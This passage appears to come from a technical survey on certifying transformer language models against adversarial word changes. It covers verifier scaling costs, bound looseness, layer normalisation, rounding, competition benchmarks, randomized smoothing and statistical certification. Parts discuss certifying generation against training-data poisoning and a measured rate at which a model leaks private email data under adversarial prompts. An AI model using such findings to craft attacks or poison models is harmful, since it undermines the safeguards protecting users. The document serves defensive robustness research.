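None of the verifiers described so far has certified a full-size pretrained language model against changed words. The table shows the largest transformer each method has run on. The times for CROWN-BaF and o-BuFFeT are averages from Liu and colleagues' six-layer SST network.

| Method | Largest network | Perturbation set | Words perturbed | What it proves | Computation |
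|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-BaF | 12 layers, hidden size 128 | embedding ball | 1 or 2 | label stays the same | 11 seconds per radius |
| auto_LiRPA | 1 layer, hidden size 64 | synonym substitution set | up to 6 | label stays the same | ranges, then one backward pass |
| DeepT | 12 layers, hidden size 128 | embedding ball or synonym substitution set | 1 in a ball, any number with synonyms | label stays the same | slower than CROWN-BaF, up to 24 GB of graphics memory |
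| GaLileo | 12 layers, hidden size 128 | embedding ball | mostly 1 | label stays the same, if the gap in its proof is repaired | about the same as CROWN-BaF |
| o-BuFFeT | 6 layers, hidden size 512 | embedding ball | 1 | label stays the same | 974 seconds per radius |
| Sparsemax with an exact solver | 1 layer, driving data | ball around one time step | 1 of 10 time steps | exact safe radius | under 4 minutes on average |
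| Conic bound (Ataei) | single heads of GPT-2 small | ball around normalised vectors | 5 tokens | limit on one head's output | 22 seconds per case |

BERT-base, the standard version of BERT, has 12 layers of width 768. These layers contain about 85 million weights, nine times as many as the layers of the six-layer network.

o-BuFFeT also certified radii on TinyBERT, which descends from BERT. But the SST version that Liu and colleagues tested was right only 80.9% of the time, while their other SST transformers reached 82.3% to 83.2%. This TinyBERT had apparently lost the accuracy that pretraining usually adds, so it is weak evidence that a verifier can handle pretrained models.

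### Memory and time

In a text of 128 tokens, each BERT-base layer has $128\times768=98{,}304$ outputs. If every token can change, a linear bound on one output needs a coefficient for each of the 98,304 input coordinates. One linear bound on the whole layer therefore has

$$(128\times768)^2\approx 9.7\text{ billion}$$

coefficients, which take up 39 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers. A lower and an upper bound together take up 77 gigabytes. The hidden neurons of the feed-forward part need four times as much, because there are 3,072 of them per token.

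Bounding the margin takes little memory, since its bound has a single row of 98,304 coefficients, or 0.4 megabytes. Most of the memory goes into finding the ranges of the intermediate neurons, each of which needs its own row. A verifier can process these rows in batches and keep only the resulting ranges. With 1,024 neurons per batch, the matrix shrinks from 39 to 0.4 gigabytes, but the verifier must go back through the earlier layers 96 times instead of once.

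Perturbing fewer words also saves memory. If only one word can change, forward mode needs 768 coefficients per output instead of 98,304, and one bound on the layer takes up 0.3 gigabytes. When every token is perturbed, memory grows with the square of both text length and model width, so one bound on a layer would take up 67 terabytes for a language model of width 4,096 with a 1,000-token input.

The computing time for BERT-base would be long but not prohibitive. A fully backward method must bound about 10.6 million numbers across the 12 layers, counting attention scores, feed-forward neurons and the coordinates of queries, keys and values. Suppose each number takes two backward passes, one for each limit, and each pass covers half the network on average. The total is about $2\times10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly three hours on a graphics card that sustains 20 trillion operations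 per second. Tuning the relaxations for 100 steps would take about two weeks. A research group could run this on a few texts if it led to useful certificates.

### How errors grow with depth

Loose bounds are the harder problem. A relaxation must hold over the whole range of its input, so a wider range makes it less accurate. The extra error then widens the ranges in the next layer.

A toy calculation shows how quickly the bounds can loosen with depth. Suppose each layer doubles the width $w$ of a range, and the relaxations add an error of $w^2$, as they roughly do for products. The new width is $2w+w^2=(1+w)^2-1$, and after 12 layers it is $(1+w)^{4096}-1$.

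| Width at the input | After 12 layers, no relaxation error | After 12 layers, with relaxation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 0.001 | 4.1 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 41 | $5\times10^{17}$ |

The bounds are nearly exact for the smallest input width and useless for the largest, although they differ only by a factor of 100. In this model, each added layer roughly halves the largest input width at which verification works. Real networks do not follow this simple rule, but CROWN-BaF's certified radii also fall steeply with depth.

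Linear layers add no error, but they can amplify errors from earlier layers. Shi and colleagues show that in forward mode, a linear layer with weight matrix $W$ multiplies the gap between the lower and upper coefficients by $|W|$. Suppose a neuron has 768 inputs with weights of $\pm1/\sqrt{768}$, a size that roughly preserves the length of a typical vector. If each input has an error of up to $e$, the neuron's error can reach $\sqrt{768}\,e$, or about $28e$. Backward mode can cancel part of this error.

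Ordinary pretraining does nothing to keep these errors small, because it trains a model only to predict words. CROWN's bounds were often very loose even on single attention heads of GPT-2. Certified training could help, but applying it to a large language model would mean computing bounds throughout an already expensive training run, and it might reduce accuracy more than it does on small networks.

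### Attention has no global Lipschitz bound

A proof could take less computation by using *Lipschitz constants* instead of ranges. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if its output never moves more than $K$ times as far as its input. Multiplying the constants of successive layers limits how far the final scores can move, so the proof needs only one number per layer. LipsLev certifies convolutional text classifiers this way.

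Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that ordinary dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. An example with three tokens shows why. Let the tokens be the numbers $t$, $c$ and $-c$, and let each serve as its own query, key and value. The output at the first position is

$$f(t)=\frac{t\,e^{t^2}+c\,e^{tc}-c\,e^{-tc}}{e^{t^2}+e^{tc}+e^{-tc}}.$$

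At $t=0$, the slope of $f$ is $(1+2c^2)/3$. For $c=10$ it is 67, and for $c=100$ it is about 6,700. When two values are far apart, a small change in the query can shift attention from one to the other, and no constant bounds the slope for every distance.

The products in attention are the cause, not the softmax. Ataei shows that the softmax's own Lipschitz bounds do not grow with the number of tokens or the length of their vectors.

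In a trained transformer, layer normalisation limits the length of the vectors that enter attention, so a finite Lipschitz constant exists, but it can be too large to use. Even a constant of 10 per layer would multiply to $10^{12}$ over 12 layers. Kim and colleagues designed an attention layer that has a finite constant even without a limit on vector length, because it bases scores on the distance between vectors. BERT and GPT-2 use dot products, so they would need retraining to use this design.

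### Dividing by the standard deviation

Layer normalisation creates a further problem, which most experiments on text have avoided by changing the network. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and mean $\mu$, it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i=w_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}+b_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2+\epsilon_s},$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned and $\epsilon_s$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. To bound the division, a verifier relaxes the squares, the square root, the reciprocal and finally a product.

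Most of the looseness in the bounds comes from the squares $(x_i-\mu)^2$. As Shi and colleagues explain, the linear lower bound on each square must not fall below zero, because the next step takes a square root. If the range of $x_i-\mu$ includes zero, the only such bound they can use is the constant 0. When this happens for many coordinates, the lower bound on $\sigma$ becomes very small and the upper bound on the output becomes very large.

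A vector of 256 coordinates, half of them $1$ and half $-1$, has mean 0, length 16 and standard deviation 1. If it moves by up to 1.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm, its length stays at least 14.5, so $\sigma$ never falls below $14.5/16\approx0.91$. But nearly all of the movement could go into any single coordinate, so each coordinate ranges from about $-0.5$ to $2.5$ if it started at $1$, or from about $-2.5$ to $0.5$ if it started at $-1$. Because all these ranges include zero, the verifier can prove only that $\sigma\ge\sqrt{\epsilon_s}$. BERT sets $\epsilon_s$ to $10^{-12}$, so the upper bound on $1/\sigma$ can be as high as a million, although the true maximum is about 1.1.

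Shi and colleagues measured the effect by training transformers with three versions of layer normalisation. The table gives their average results for $\ell_2$ balls around one word on Yelp.

| Layers | Layer normalisation | Accuracy (%) | Certified radius | Distance to nearest harmful word | Radius ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | standard | 91.7 | 0.019 | 15.4 | 0.1% |
| 1 | centring only | 91.5 | 0.483 | 1.0 | 48% |
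| 1 | none | 91.4 | 0.447 | 0.9 | 49% |
| 2 | standard | 92.0 | 0.002 | 15.5 | 0.02% |
| 2 | centring only | 91.5 | 0.149 | 1.1 | 14% |
| 2 | none | 91.5 | 0.154 | 1.0 | 15% |

The radii understate the difference. The standard networks normalise the embeddings before the first layer, so the overall size of the embeddings hardly matters. This probably explains why the nearest harmful word is about 15 times as far away in these networks. The last column corrects for this difference in scale and shows the standard version doing several hundred times worse. Some of that gap could come from the networks themselves, since the true safe radius is unknown, but the example with 256 coordinates shows that the bounds alone can fail this badly.

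Dropping the division lowered accuracy on Yelp by at most half a percentage point and raised the two-layer network's accuracy on SST from 82.5% to 83.5%. Most later text experiments use the same simplification.

Other researchers avoid the division in different ways. The vision transformers in the yearly verification competition use batch normalisation, which divides by a number fixed after training and is therefore linear. Ataei's bounds for a single attention head start after layer normalisation. To relate the head's output to GPT-2's choice between two next words, Ataei treats the scale of the final layer normalisation as fixed.

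A better bound seems possible, because $\sigma$ depends on the length of the centred vector, which the example bounded with a single subtraction. However, this requires a limit on how far the whole vector can move, which the separate ranges of its coordinates do not provide. Removing the division by $\sigma$ from BERT or GPT-2 would require retraining.

### Generated text

A classifier chooses among a few labels, but a language model writes its answer one token at a time. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that changing one token alters the distribution of all later tokens, and that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token answers.

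If the model always picks the most probable token, a verifier could in principle work through the output one token at a time. Once it has proved that the first token is the same for every allowed prompt, it can treat that token as fixed when it bounds the second. An answer of 100 tokens would require positive lower bounds on about five million margins, one for each rival token at each step. If any of these bounds is not positive, the verifier must follow every continuation that it could not rule out. This seems likely to happen, since ordinary sentences contain many points where two words would fit equally well.

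A guarantee that an answer never changes is also stricter than most users need. Ghitu and Wicker call this property *stability* and contrast it with *validity*, which requires only that the model never produce an output from a defined harmful set. In one of their examples, validity allows a cleaning tip to begin with "To" instead of "You", but not to recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. However, someone has to define the harmful set, and the proof must cover every way of reaching it.

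Their own certificates protect against tampering with the training data. They train separate models on separate parts of the data and let the models vote on each token. If the winning token leads by at least $2k+1$ votes, changing $k$ training examples cannot alter the choice. In one experiment with models trained on human preferences, they certified stability for 8 tokens. The method gives no guarantee about changed words in a prompt.

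### Rounding errors

Most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the order of operations can change the answer. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0, while $1+(10^8-10^8)$ gives 1. The same network can therefore produce slightly different scores on different hardware or software, and a margin that is barely positive in theory may be negative on a particular machine.

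Rounding can also make a very small certified radius meaningless. On the three-layer Yelp network, interval bound propagation certified an average radius of $7\times10^{-10}$, but neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart. A perturbation within that radius therefore can't change a 32-bit coordinate near 1. Large language models often run with 16-bit numbers, which are much farther apart.

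The organisers of the verification competition changed their rules because of rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated a limit by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a counterexample must now lie exactly within the allowed inputs, and the organisers recompute its output with one fixed software version. If the output meets the conditions only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample does not count against another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how a program carries out the computation.

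A verifier can account for rounding error by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This widens the bounds slightly at every operation, and large models have many more operations. Among the competing tools, PyRAT is claimed to be sound under rounding when it runs on a CPU. Rounding is still a smaller obstacle than loose relaxations, because rounding error is unlikely in practice to invalidate a proof whose margin is much larger than the error.

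### Transformers in the verification competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranks seven tools, two of which, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, are listed as supporting transformers.

The 2026 competition included a 2023 benchmark of two vision transformers. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it and kept the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. They have two and three layers, three attention heads each and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, whereas BERT-base has about 110 million. They classify small colour photographs with accuracies of 59.8% and 62.2%. Tools have 100 seconds for each of 200 images, in which each pixel may change by at most 1/255. Even these networks did not have ordinary training, because the team trained both on attacked images and added a small interval-bound term to the loss of one.

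Other benchmarks include much larger networks, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One image classifier has 138 million parameters, more than BERT-base, but its only nonlinear operations are ReLUs and maxima, and some of its tasks change a single pixel. Another benchmark has image generators with up to 68 million parameters, and some of its models are vision transformers. Only five input numbers vary in that benchmark, so a verifier can split the input into pieces. Ten intervals per number give 100,000 pieces, whereas ten intervals for each of the 768 coordinates of one BERT embedding would give $10^{768}$. The text benchmark, safeNLP, has no models with attention.

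### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

*Randomized smoothing* reaches larger models by certifying a different classifier, one that runs the original model on many noisy copies of a text and returns the most common label. The proof treats the original model as a black box, so it doesn't depend on the model's depth or layer normalisation.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applied this idea to synonym substitution and used it to certify BERT-based classifiers. Its noise randomly replaces words with related words. If an attacker replaces a word, the list the noise draws from also changes, but the old and new lists usually share many words.

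Suppose each list has 10 words, the noise picks each with equal probability, and 8 words are on both the old and the new list. The two distributions overlap by 0.8. If the attacker replaces two words, the distributions of noisy texts overlap by at least $0.8^2=0.64$, so the probability of any label changes by at most 0.36. Suppose the model labels at least 93% of the noisy copies of the original text as positive. After any two replacements, it still labels at least $93-36=57\%$ of them as positive, so the vote stays the same. With three replacements, the guaranteed share is only 44%, which is too low to certify the vote.

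The 93% in this calculation has to be estimated by sampling, because there are too many noisy copies to check them all. The certificate therefore holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%, and there is a small chance that an unlucky sample produced a false certificate. Apart from this chance, the certificate covers every allowed replacement.

*Text-CRS* (2024) extends smoothing to reordering, inserting and deleting words. Both methods require the deployed system to classify many noisy copies of each text, which takes more computation than running the model once. More noise increases the overlap between the distributions of noisy copies for the original and altered texts, but it also makes the texts harder to classify. A certificate for the vote over these copies does not guarantee how the original model will classify a single text without added noise.

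### Estimating how often a model behaves well

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives up worst-case guarantees to certify much larger systems. Lumos is a programming language for describing a probability distribution over prompts and a test of whether a response is acceptable. For instance, a user might build a graph of related harmful questions and let the program pick random paths through it as conversations. The program draws $N$ independent prompts and counts the number $k$ of acceptable responses.

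From these two numbers, a standard statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives a lower and an upper limit on the true probability $p$ of an acceptable response:

$$\Pr\bigl(p_{\text{low}}\le p\le p_{\text{high}}\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The outer probability is over the random choice of prompts. With $1-\delta=95\%$, at least 95% of repeated experiments would produce an interval that contains $p$. If all 50 responses are acceptable, the lower limit is about 0.93. Showing that $p$ is at least 0.99 takes 368 prompts with no failures.

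The largest model whose size Chaudhary and colleagues give is Qwen-3, with 4 billion parameters. They found with 95% confidence that it had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when prompts were drawn from their adversarial distribution. A separate deterministic verifier handled the randomness of the model's output for each prompt. They also tested Qwen-VL, which reads both images and text, on driving scenes with right turns in the rain, and put an upper bound of 10% on its probability of responding safely.

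Chaudhary and colleagues argue that methods that analyse a model's weights do not scale to large pretrained models, lose too much precision and cannot be used when the weights are secret. They also consider isolated failures inevitable with so many possible prompts, so they describe statistical certification as the strongest guarantee attainable in practice. Their results show that statistical certification can expose frequent failures in models that no LiRPA verifier can handle.

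A certified probability does not, however, rule out rare failures. If a program sampled uniformly from the 95 trillion versions of the earlier 20-word sentence, a certified 99% probability of keeping the label would still allow up to 950 billion versions that change it. An attacker needs only one of these and would search for it rather than sample at random.
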